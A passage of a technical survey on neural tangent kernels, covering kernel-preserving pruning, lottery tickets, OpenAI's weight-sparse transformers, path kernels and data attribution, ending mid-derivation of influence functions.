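If the kernel determines how a network trains, a pruned network with the same kernel as the dense network should train the same way. Some pruning methods try to choose a mask that preserves the kernel. Others use training to determine which weights to keep, and the theory of fixed masks does not cover the resulting masks.

### Copying the dense network's kernel

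Liu and Zenke (2020), in *Finding trainable sparse networks through Neural Tangent Transfer*, look for a sparse network, the student, that imitates an untrained dense network, the teacher. Let f and Θ be the teacher's outputs and empirical kernel at initialization on N inputs, and f′ and Θ′ the student's. Neural Tangent Transfer (NTT) minimizes

(1/N) ‖f′ − f‖² + (γ²/N²) ‖Θ′ − Θ‖²,

where γ sets the importance of the second term. The objective contains no labels. Two linearized networks that start with equal outputs and equal kernels give the same outputs on those inputs throughout training, whatever the labels are.

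NTT copies the teacher and removes the smallest weights. It then adjusts the remaining weights by gradient descent on this objective, choosing the mask again by magnitude every few steps. This produces a new set of starting weights as well as a mask.

In a small test with the handwritten digits 0 and 1, the outputs of a student with 90% sparsity changed during training in nearly the same way as its teacher's, while those of a random sparse network changed differently. The table gives test accuracies in percent for a network with four convolutional layers that keeps the same fraction of weights in every layer. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

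| Dataset | Density | Random mask, rescaled weights | SNIP | NTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 66.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 57.2 | 55.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 37.2 | 27.8 | 52.1 |
| SVHN | 5% | 79.6 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
| SVHN | 3% | 75.2 | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| SVHN | 1% | 48.5 | 43.6 | 71.6 |

NTT's advantage is largest at 1% density. It nearly disappears when the methods can divide the remaining weights freely among the layers, with NTT beating SNIP on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 percentage points at 5% density and 1.7 at 1%.

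The matching paths suggest that the kernel at initialization carries information about later training. The accuracies are weaker evidence because NTT had already optimized its starting weights and the other methods had not, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from matching the kernel.

Liu and Zenke prove that a perfect match leads to identical training only for linear models, f(x) = a · x. Even for these models, a perfect match is almost impossible, because the student's kernel sums over only the surviving inputs. Its diagonal equals the teacher's only if every removed input is zero in all the examples.

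### Preserving the sum of the eigenvalues

Comparing whole Gram matrices is too expensive for large networks. Wang, Li and Sun (2023), in *NTK-SAP*, use only the trace, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. One can estimate it without calculating any gradients for individual examples. If Δθ is a small random change in the parameters, with variance ε in each, then

E‖f(θ + Δθ) − f(θ)‖² ≈ ε × trace(Θ₀).

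NTK-SAP scores each weight by how strongly its mask entry affects the left-hand side, and removes the lowest-scoring weights over 20 to 100 rounds. It uses random noise as input and draws new starting weights for each batch, so the mask does not depend on the weights from which the network later trains. The graphon theory assumes this independence, which SNIP and SynFlow violate.

Other scores use an upper bound on the trace. *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization* and its successors derive this bound by splitting the kernel into two parts, one for the strength of each path through the network and one for the paths that the data activate.

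The table shows NTK-SAP's test accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, next to other methods that prune at initialization.

| | ResNet-18, 89% sparse | ResNet-18, 96% sparse | ResNet-50, 89% sparse | ResNet-50, 96% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 70.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| NTK-SAP | 58.9 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 60.8 |
| GraSP | 58.2 | 49.2 | 67.7 | 59.7 |
| SynFlow | 57.3 | 45.7 | 66.8 | 58.9 |
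| Random | 54.5 | 42.8 | 65.3 | 56.5 |
| Magnitude | 58.8 | 48.5 | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| SNIP | 57.4 | 45.0 | 61.0 | 40.7 |

NTK-SAP came first in every column, but it led the runner-up by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. It beat random pruning by 3 to 7 points and was 8 to 21 points below the dense network.

Infinite-width theory does not predict this gain. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, a mask that leaves the first weight matrix intact changes only the speed of learning, which adjusting the learning rate can also do. The higher final accuracy must come from something else, such as the finite width or the way the score distributes the weights among layers.

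Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications the kernel of a finite network "may differ drastically" from its infinite-width limit. They therefore offer a second justification. They argue that the weights probably move widely through the parameter space during training, so an average over random weights approximates an average over the training run. This conflicts with the infinite-width theory, which assumes that the weights barely move.

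In their ResNet-20 experiments, the dense network's eigenvalues changed throughout training. At 98.2% sparsity, the eigenvalues of every pruned network departed from the dense network's, although NTK-SAP's stayed closest for the first few epochs (passes through the data). The two best methods, NTK-SAP and GraSP, however, kept almost the same relative eigenvalues throughout training. The score is useful in practice, but its success is not evidence that these networks follow a fixed kernel.

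### Lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a dense random network contains a sparse subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. They found tickets by training the dense network, removing the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest final magnitudes, resetting the others to their starting values and repeating. Ten rounds leave 11% of the weights.

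This procedure works less well for larger networks. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) describes two variants that improve its accuracy. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Both variants transfer information from the dense network to the sparse one.

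In the lazy regime, this search would find nearly the same mask as magnitude pruning before training. Weights in the NTK parameterization start with a standard deviation of 1 and move by at most about 1/√n, or 0.01 at width 10,000. Pruning to the largest 10% keeps weights whose magnitude exceeds 1.645. Only weights that started within 0.01 of this cutoff can cross it during training, so at most about 2% of the kept weights can drop out.

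Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling a trained network's mask within each layer reduces accuracy, unlike shuffling a mask chosen at initialization. The trained network's mask must therefore contain information that the starting weights alone did not provide, so training must have moved the weights substantially.

Once the weights move that far, the mask is no longer independent of the starting weights. Suppose training raises a group of weights by 0.5 and pruning then keeps those whose final absolute value exceeds 1.645. A weight that started at 1.2 survives, but one that started at −1.2 does not. Of the survivors, 89% started out positive. After rewinding, their mean is 1.18, while the theorems require a mean of zero.

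The surviving weights also depend on one another, because the same training labels helped select all of them. The law of large numbers for independent neurons therefore no longer gives the kernel of the rewound network. A graphon does not solve this problem, because it records where the connections are but not which initial values tend to survive there.

### Learning the signs

The signs of the weights seem to be the most useful information a sparse network inherits. Gadhikar and colleagues studied ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, using three methods that learn a mask during training. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse phases, RiGL moves connections, and STR learns a threshold below which weights become zero. They then retrained the network with each learned mask from different starting weights. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

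| | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned mask, final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned mask, signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.7 |
| Learned mask, final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Learned mask, random weights | 70.6 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

Using the final signs recovered the full accuracy, while using the final magnitudes added at most half a percentage point to the accuracy of random weights. In the original runs, about half of the surviving weights ended with the opposite sign, so the starting signs predicted the final ones no better than chance. Most of these flips happened within the first ten epochs.

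A lazy network cannot change the signs of half its weights. If weights with a standard deviation of 1 move by 0.01, only the 0.8% that started within 0.01 of zero can change sign. Some of the observed flips may be incidental, for instance if weight decay shrinks a weight until noise can push it past zero, but a network in which half the signs change has not stayed near its starting point.

Sparse networks trained from scratch also flip many signs, but they keep doing so after epoch 10 without settling on a stable set. Sign-In, Gadhikar and colleagues' method, makes useful flips easier by replacing each weight with a product of two numbers, a × b. Under gradient flow, the product moves a² + b² times as fast as an ordinary weight. If a and b are equal in size, this factor shrinks to zero as the product approaches zero, and the weight gets stuck there. Sign-In therefore regularly resets the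 two numbers so that a² − b² = 1, without changing their product.

The method improved sparse training from scratch, even with random masks, but did not reach the accuracy of methods that begin with a dense phase. Gadhikar and colleagues also prove that no such reparameterization can fully replace the sign flips of dense training.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The language models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are even further from the fixed-mask theory, because their mask changes throughout training. After every optimizer step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the fraction over the first half of training to a final density of about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return.

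These models also have very few connections per neuron. Most of the experiments used a width of 2,048, where a density of 1 in 1,000 would leave the average neuron with about two inputs. The procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights to avoid dead neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes "a few dozen connections" per neuron.

The infinite-width limit requires the signals entering different neurons to have nearly the same strength. In the ReLU networks considered earlier, the squared strength varies between neurons with a relative standard deviation of √(5/k), where k is the number of inputs. This is 7% for 1,000 inputs, 46% for 24 and 112% for four. A neuron with four inputs receives no signal in one case out of 16, because all its inputs are zero.

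Widening the network does not help if the number of nonzero weights stays constant, as in some of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, because each neuron then has even fewer inputs. If the number of inputs per neuron stayed fixed, the average over infinitely many neurons might still converge, but to a different kernel. The recursion for that kernel would have to track the whole distribution of signal strengths instead of one covariance per layer.

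Gao and colleagues base their claim that the models are interpretable on circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a task without the rest. They do not use the NTK in their argument, and the kernels they discuss are programs that multiply matrices on graphics processors.

The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks written for the study, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes (individual neurons and channels) that could still solve the task with every other node held at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had equal overall performance, the circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in the dense models.

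One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

The strongest evidence comes from a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, though nobody had used the mistake to find the circuit.

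The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between the two, so that a sparse model can help explain a dense one.

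### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A circuit that solves a task may work differently from the full model. A replication on short English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but raised several doubts about the circuit search. In one test, the task was to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing the right pronoun had about ten nodes.

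Some circuits also left out an attention pattern that the full model relied on, and some nodes responded to different things inside the circuit than in the full model. In another test, the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

These findings concern the search for circuits rather than sparse training itself. The replication also set removed activations to zero instead of to their average. This gives smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so the results may not fully carry over to OpenAI's circuits.

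Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. A stricter test would replace each irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, and this test was much harder for their early circuits to pass. They defend using the average by arguing that unnatural activations should usually hurt performance rather than help it. They also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damages the model's performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter to the model, but not that they play the same role there as in the isolated circuit. A more demanding search could remove random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the other nodes, which would make it harder for a circuit to depend on one particular set of removals.

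*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the problem by setting one weight to zero at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. The method records where the predictions change, and a language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is import or from".

On new text, restoring the weight only where a good rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions.

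When the rules had to hold across ten separate samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights tested in OpenAI's model passed, compared with 9.6% in the replication's sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects passed.

This supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and it doesn't rely on the disputed circuits. But most nonzero weights have no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also refer only to nearby words, so they may miss weights that depend on the wider context.

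### A recovery guarantee without the kernel

Some theory of sparse networks does not involve the NTK. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) study whether one can recover the weights of an unknown sparse network from its outputs. Their result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Their method starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear once one knows on which training examples it is active. If X is the matrix of inputs and Dᵢ a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active examples, the outputs are

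y = Σᵢ Dᵢ X wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weight. By listing every possible pattern Dᵢ in advance, one turns the search for the network into a linear problem with a sparse solution. The kernel limit also makes the network linear, but it does so by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Here they can move any distance.

Iterative hard thresholding solves the linear problem by repeatedly taking a gradient step and setting all but the largest entries to zero. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci prove that this algorithm finds the true weights with high probability if the inputs are Gaussian, each neuron in the unknown network is active on a minimum share of the examples, and any two neurons differ in their activity on a minimum share.

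The proof's conditions are far stricter than the experiments need, as with the guaranteed widths for kernel-like training. The algorithm must keep at least 32 times as many entries as the true network has weights. With the constants in the proof, even a true network with ten nonzero weights would then require more than 10¹¹ training examples. The list of patterns can also be extremely long, so the experiments use a random selection of patterns and update it during training.

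In this form, the algorithm often did better than the lottery ticket procedure on small problems. With ten hidden neurons and 100 nonzero weights, it distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s with 99.2% accuracy, while the lottery ticket procedure performed at chance. With 1,000 nonzero weights and all ten digits, the algorithm reached 88.7% accuracy and the lottery ticket procedure 77.7%.

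## Kernels that describe a trained finite network

The kernel of an ordinary-sized network usually changes during training, so the infinite-width kernel is a poor guide to the trained network's individual predictions. Interpretability researchers instead use two kernels computed from the network's own gradients: the empirical kernel at the end of training, and the path kernel, which accumulates gradient similarities over the training run. No general theorem establishes that regression with the end-of-training kernel reproduces the network. The path kernel reproduces it exactly, but only because of how it is constructed.

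### The after-training kernel

Let θ* be the trained parameters, f* the trained network's output and Θ* the empirical kernel computed at θ*, which *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) calls the after kernel. The conjecture is that kernel regression with Θ* gives the same function as the network:

f*(x) ≈ Θ*(x, X) Θ*⁻¹ y.

The infinite-width theorem does not imply this, because the kernel stays constant during training in the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied. If the kernel changes, the exact equation df/dt = −Θₜ(f − y) still holds, but the final function depends on the kernel at every point in training.

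Suppose there is one training example with label 1, and all outputs start at zero. Early in training, a new input's similarity to the example is 0.2 times the example's similarity to itself. Later the ratio is 0.8. If the kernel switches when the training output has reached 0.5, the output on the new input ends at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, while regression with the final kernel predicts 0.8. If the kernel switches when the training output is only 0.05, the output on the new input ends at 0.77. The conjecture works well if the kernel changes before the network has learned much. After that, the kernel may still grow by a constant factor, because this affects only the speed of learning.

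In one case the conjecture holds at any width. Let a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases train on the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² plus a weight-decay penalty ½μ‖θ‖², until the gradient is zero. Then

θ* = (1/μ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f*(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ; θ*).

Multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^(L+1), and it follows that θ* · ∇f(x; θ*) = (L + 1) f*(x). Combining the two equations gives

f*(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Θ*(x, xᵢ),  αᵢ = (yᵢ − f*(xᵢ)) / (μ(L + 1)).

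These are exactly the weights of kernel ridge regression with the constant ρ = μ(L + 1). The argument also covers a pruned network with a fixed mask, but it fails if the network has biases or normalization layers, or if training stops early. *Properties of the After Kernel* mentions that, under certain conditions, training a classifier to convergence gives the same model as using the after-training kernel in a support vector machine, a kernel classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin.

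### Silent alignment

Without weight decay, whether the final kernel describes the trained network depends on when the kernel changes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found conditions under which it changes early enough. The network starts with very small weights, so its kernel and output are both close to zero. The kernel then changes direction while the loss barely moves, and afterwards changes only in size. The authors call this silent alignment and prove that it makes the final function equal to regression with the final kernel, up to an error that vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

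They work this out for a network without an activation function, f(x) = a · Wx, that learns the target s β · x, where β is a unit vector and s sets the size of the labels. Its kernel is

Θₜ(x, x′) = (Wx) · (Wx′) + ‖a‖² x · x′.

If the inputs are whitened (they vary equally in every direction), the first layer turns toward β by about t = 1/s. From then on the kernel is proportional to (β · x)(β · x′) + x · x′. The loss does not fall until about t = (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel aligns at about t = 1 and the loss falls at about t = 9. In deeper networks both times grow at the same rate as σ shrinks, so the calculation does not guarantee a gap, although alignment still came first in simulations.

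The effect also appeared in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel had aligned by about t = 50, before the loss began to fall at about t = 300. Regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, matched the network's predictions on test images.

On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell, and the trained network did not match regression with its final kernel. The final kernel still gave a much better approximation than the initial one. Most practical networks start from larger weights and train on data that is far from white, so silent alignment does not justify the conjecture for them.

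### Evidence from ordinary training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when a network acquires a useful kernel. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 up to some epoch, linearized it there, and then trained only the linearized version. Linearizing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearizing at initialization. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

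The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then changed at a slow, steady rate. In the first few epochs, ordinary training beat linearized training even at a very low learning rate, so large steps alone don't explain the difference.

These results show that the kernel adapts to the data early in training, but they test a weaker claim than the conjecture. The linearized model starts from the function the network has already learned, so its low error does not come from the kernel alone. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearized training at the point with the best test error, and they compared error rates rather than individual predictions.

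*Properties of the After Kernel* tests the kernel without that head start by training a support vector machine (SVM) on it. For a good part of the network's training, the SVM's test error was much lower than the network's, so the two cannot have been the same function at that stage. The kernel may contain useful information that the network's output does not yet reflect.

The kernel changes in response to the labels during training, but not always for the better. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021, *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*) relabeled CIFAR-10 images according to the signs of successive eigenvectors of the initial kernel. Both the networks and their linearized versions did worse as the eigenvalues became smaller, so the initial kernel correctly ranked the tasks by difficulty. The linearized versions were considerably more accurate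 than the networks on these tasks. When the labels instead depended on which side of a plane an input lay, the networks did better than their linearized versions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results on the eigenvector tasks to the change in the networks' kernel during training. This change speeds up fitting the training labels but can lead to overfitting. The initial kernel can thus help predict which of two tasks is harder, even when it gives the wrong accuracy for both.

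A more recent test supports the conjecture. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a network that predicts a material's critical temperature with ridge regression using the network's kernel. The network's two reported errors were 2.11 and 7.20 kelvin. The corresponding regression errors were 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin with the trained kernel, and 21.7 and 31.9 kelvin with the kernel at initialization. Most of what the network learned therefore seems to be in the trained kernel. But this test, too, compares overall errors rather than predictions for individual materials.

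### The cost of the full kernel

A classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own gradient. With O outputs, the kernel between two inputs is an O × O matrix, and the Gram matrix of N examples is NO × NO. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so its Gram matrix has 250 billion entries and takes up more than 1.8 terabytes.

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyze the pseudo-NTK, an approximation that needs only about 18 gigabytes. It is the ordinary kernel of one combined output, which is the sum of all O outputs divided by √O. In a wide network at initialization, the gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal and their kernels are nearly equal, so the O × O table is close to a single number times the identity matrix, and the pseudo-NTK approximates that number. For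 fully connected ReLU networks of width n, they prove that the relative error shrinks as 1/√n.

The proof covers only initialization, while interpretability methods mostly need the kernel after training. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the pseudo-NTK and the full kernel differed increasingly in size and eigenvalues during training. Yet regression with either kernel gave almost the same predictions after 50 epochs. Mohamadi and colleagues have no explanation for this. The pseudo-NTK also usually gave higher test accuracy than the full kernel it is meant to approximate.

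Cross-entropy may contribute to the divergence. Under this loss, an example's errors sum to zero over the classes, so without weight decay the sum of the classes' output weights keeps its random initial value. The pseudo-NTK is computed from the sum of the outputs, so in a trained classifier it combines the learned features with these random summed weights. The trace NTK in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by adding up the kernels of the separate outputs.

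The lower computational requirements let Mohamadi and colleagues run regression on all of CIFAR-10. Kernels from trained weights gave better accuracy than kernels from initial weights, and in some convolutional networks the kernel kept changing until epoch 150. They contrast this with the work of Fort and colleagues, who used only 500 images, although that work also found slow change throughout training. For models that start from pretrained weights, *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) raises the possibility of computing the kernel at those weights instead of at a random initialization.

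### From parameter updates to the path kernel

The path kernel starts from the fact that a trained network's output is its initial output plus all the changes made in training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, assigned these changes to the training examples. Let ℓᵢ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i, which is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the squared loss. Under gradient flow up to time T,

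f*(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′(t) Θₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

The path kernel is the same integral without the loss derivative:

P(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ Θₜ(x, x′) dt.

Domingos multiplies and divides each term of the sum by P(x, xᵢ), which gives

f*(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ),

where aᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted by Θₜ(x, xᵢ). *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that a changing learning rate only adds another factor inside the integral.

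The formula's weights αᵢ depend on the input x, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas in ordinary kernel regression they are the same for every new input. This dependence removes most of the formula's content, because one training example x₁ and any nonzero kernel k can then reproduce any function f, with the weight a(x) = f(x)/k(x, x₁). For this reason, Atanasov and colleagues do not count the construction as a kernel method in the usual sense.

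The path kernel uses gradients at weights that training has already changed, so it includes any features the network has learned. It therefore does not imply Domingos's further conclusion that deep learning relies on predefined features, the gradients, rather than discovering new representations.

*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) removes the dependence on x by moving the size of ℓᵢ′ into the kernel, which leaves weights of +1 or −1. This requires that no ℓᵢ′ changes sign during training. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that the resulting function is not symmetric in its two inputs and so is not a kernel.

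### An exact version for finite steps

Actual training takes finite steps, and Bell and colleagues derive a formula that is exact for them. Step s of gradient descent moves the parameters from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. Averaging the gradient for a new input along the straight line between the two points gives

gₛ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) du.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the step changes the output on x by exactly gₛ(x) · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ). Inserting the gradient descent update and adding up the steps gives

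f*(x) = f₀(x) − η Σₛ Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(θₛ) gₛ(x) · ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ).

A network with one parameter and output θ² shows why the average is necessary. Suppose it starts at θ = 0.5, with label 1, squared loss and learning rate 0.5. One step moves θ to 0.875, a change of 0.375, and raises the output by 0.516. Multiplying the change in θ by the gradient at the start of the step, which is 1, gives a rise of only 0.375. Multiplying it by the average gradient over the step, 1.375, gives the full 0.516. On MNIST, Bell and colleagues found a clear mismatch with the network when they evaluated the gradient once per step, and close agreement when they averaged it over 200 points.

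The formula describes a separate kernel machine for each step. These combine into one if ℓᵢ′ never changes, which is true for cross-entropy if one takes the log-probabilities as the network's outputs. The derivative is then always −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the shrinking errors show up in the gradients of the log-probabilities instead. The initial output must also be the same for every input, which Bell and colleagues achieve by setting the last layer to zero.

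To make the kernel symmetric, they had to treat training and test inputs differently, and they note that the representation's output is not guaranteed to be continuous. The kernel also behaved unlike a usual similarity measure. In a simple problem with three clusters, its values did not follow the distance between points and grew in most directions away from the training data.

The kernel is also not unique, because Bell and colleagues could have connected the steps by other paths. Suppose the output on a new input is θ₁θ₂, and one step moves both parameters from 0 to 1. One training example caused the change in θ₁ and another caused the change in θ₂. Along the straight line, each example receives half of the credit for the output. Along a path that changes θ₁ before θ₂, the second example receives all of it. The credits sum exactly to the network's output along either path.

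### ExPLAIND and the AdamW optimizer

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extend the formula to AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. AdamW follows a running average of past gradients, divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, and slightly shrinks all weights at every step. The output becomes

f*(x) = f₀(x) − Σₛ Σᵢ gₛ(x) · hₛ(xᵢ) − Σₛ gₛ(x) · rₛ.

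Here rₛ = ηₛμθₛ is the shrinkage from weight decay, and hₛ(xᵢ) is the part of step s that comes from example i:

hₛ(xᵢ) = Σ_q cₛ,q ∇ℓᵢ(θ_q) / (√vₛ + ε).

The sum runs over all steps q up to s whose batch contained the example. The factor cₛ,q contains the learning rate and shrinks as the gradient gets older, vₛ is the running average of squared gradients, and ε is a small constant. The formula treats vₛ as fixed, although it also depends on the training examples. It therefore leaves out the effect of an example that slows training by enlarging vₛ.

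Each dot product is a sum over parameters, so the output splits into one score for every combination of training step, parameter and training example. Summing the scores for a layer, a class of examples or a phase of training gives its influence on the output.

Eichin and colleagues checked the formula on three small networks. The table gives the share of each network's classifications that the formula reproduced, by the number of points used to average the gradient over each step.

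| Network | Task | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |

They also used the scores to prune the trained MNIST network, keeping the highest-scoring weights and leaving the output layer intact. At sparsities from 70% to 99%, accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that prunes by magnitude and retrains after each round. The outputs also stayed closer to the original network's, but this comparison favors ExPLAIND because retraining moves a network away from its original outputs. The scores measure the effect of a weight's changes during training, while pruning also removes its starting value, so good accuracy was not guaranteed.

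### Grokking and a language model

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data long before it generalizes. By step 800, the modular-addition transformer had nearly perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy was still close to zero. It reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. By these scores, the output layer had the most influence during memorization. The attention and middle layers then became more important, followed by the input embedding. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers form a general representation first and that the outer layers then adapt to it.

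They tested this by copying the attention layer and the first layer after it from the trained model into a randomly initialized one. The new model generalized within 200 steps and skipped the memorization phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect. The scores had only suggested which layers to test, so the causal evidence comes from these transplants.

The second study covers EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Only 37 checkpoints were available, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each, using a batch of 3,072 text sequences. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss with an average error below 0.01% of the average change. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. After that, the attention layers contributed more. The actual training between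 checkpoints may have differed from these simulated updates.

A full decomposition is computationally demanding because it needs the parameters at every step. For the MNIST network, Eichin and colleagues could drop about 40% of the steps and still reproduce the predictions accurately.

### Why exactness is not explanation

The path-kernel formula follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it holds at any width and sparsity, whether the network generalizes well or has memorized random labels. If the formula reproduces all of a network's classifications, that confirms the numerical integration is accurate, but it is not evidence about how the network works. Regression with the after-training kernel can fail to match the network, so a match is evidence about how the network works.

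The formula also cannot predict a network's behavior before training, because its features are gradients along the path that training takes, which is known only once training finishes. Changing the data or the learning rate changes both the path and the kernel.

For the same reason, an example's score does not measure the effect of removing it. Suppose a training set contains two copies of an example and the network trains until it fits all the labels. Each copy receives half the credit, but removing one may hardly change the final network, because the network still trains on the other.

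Eichin and colleagues measured how well the scores predict such changes. They retrained the cats-and-dogs network on random halves of its data and compared its outputs with the sums of the corresponding scores. The correlation was only 0.06, about the same as the 0.05 for TRAK and TracIn, two existing data attribution methods. Eichin and colleagues point out that the scores describe one training run, while the test uses networks trained on different data.

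## Tracing predictions to training examples

The usual goal of data attribution is to find what a network would have predicted without a certain training example. Retraining the network without the example gives the answer, but it takes a full training run per example. For a model that is linear in its parameters, a formula gives the answer for every example from a single fit. Many attribution methods linearize the network to use this formula.

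### Leaving one example out

Kernel ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the training labels,

f(x) = Θ(x, X)(Θ + ρI)⁻¹ y = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) yᵢ,

where hᵢ(x) is the amount by which the prediction at x rises if label i rises by 1. Let f₋ᵢ be the predictor fitted without example i. Now put the example back, but with f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) as its label. The predictor f₋ᵢ already fits that label exactly, so refitting changes nothing. Removing example i therefore has the same effect as changing its label from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ):

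f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

Setting x = xᵢ and solving for the unknown error on the right gives

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ(xᵢ)).

Every term on the right-hand side now comes from the fit to all the data. The example's leverage, hᵢ(xᵢ), measures how strongly its label determines its own prediction. As the ridge constant goes to zero, the numerator and denominator both approach zero, but their ratio approaches αᵢ/(Θ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where αᵢ is the example's weight in kernel regression.

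Removing a training example can change a prediction by an amount very different from that example's term in the kernel sum. In the earlier example with training inputs at 0° (label 1) and 60° (label 0), the prediction at −60° was 0.62, and the second example contributed only 0.017 of it. Removing that example lowers the prediction by 0.15, to 0.47, because fitting the label 0 at 60° had raised the first example's weight from 0.5 to 0.643, and the weight returns to 0.5 without it.

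At infinite width, this formula gives the average result of retraining the network, because the kernel depends on the architecture and the initialization but not on the training data. In a finite network that learns features, removing an example can also change the kernel, and the formula does not include that change.

### The classical influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Let the parameters θ* minimize the sum of the example losses ℒⱼ, and lower the weight of example i by ε. The new minimum satisfies

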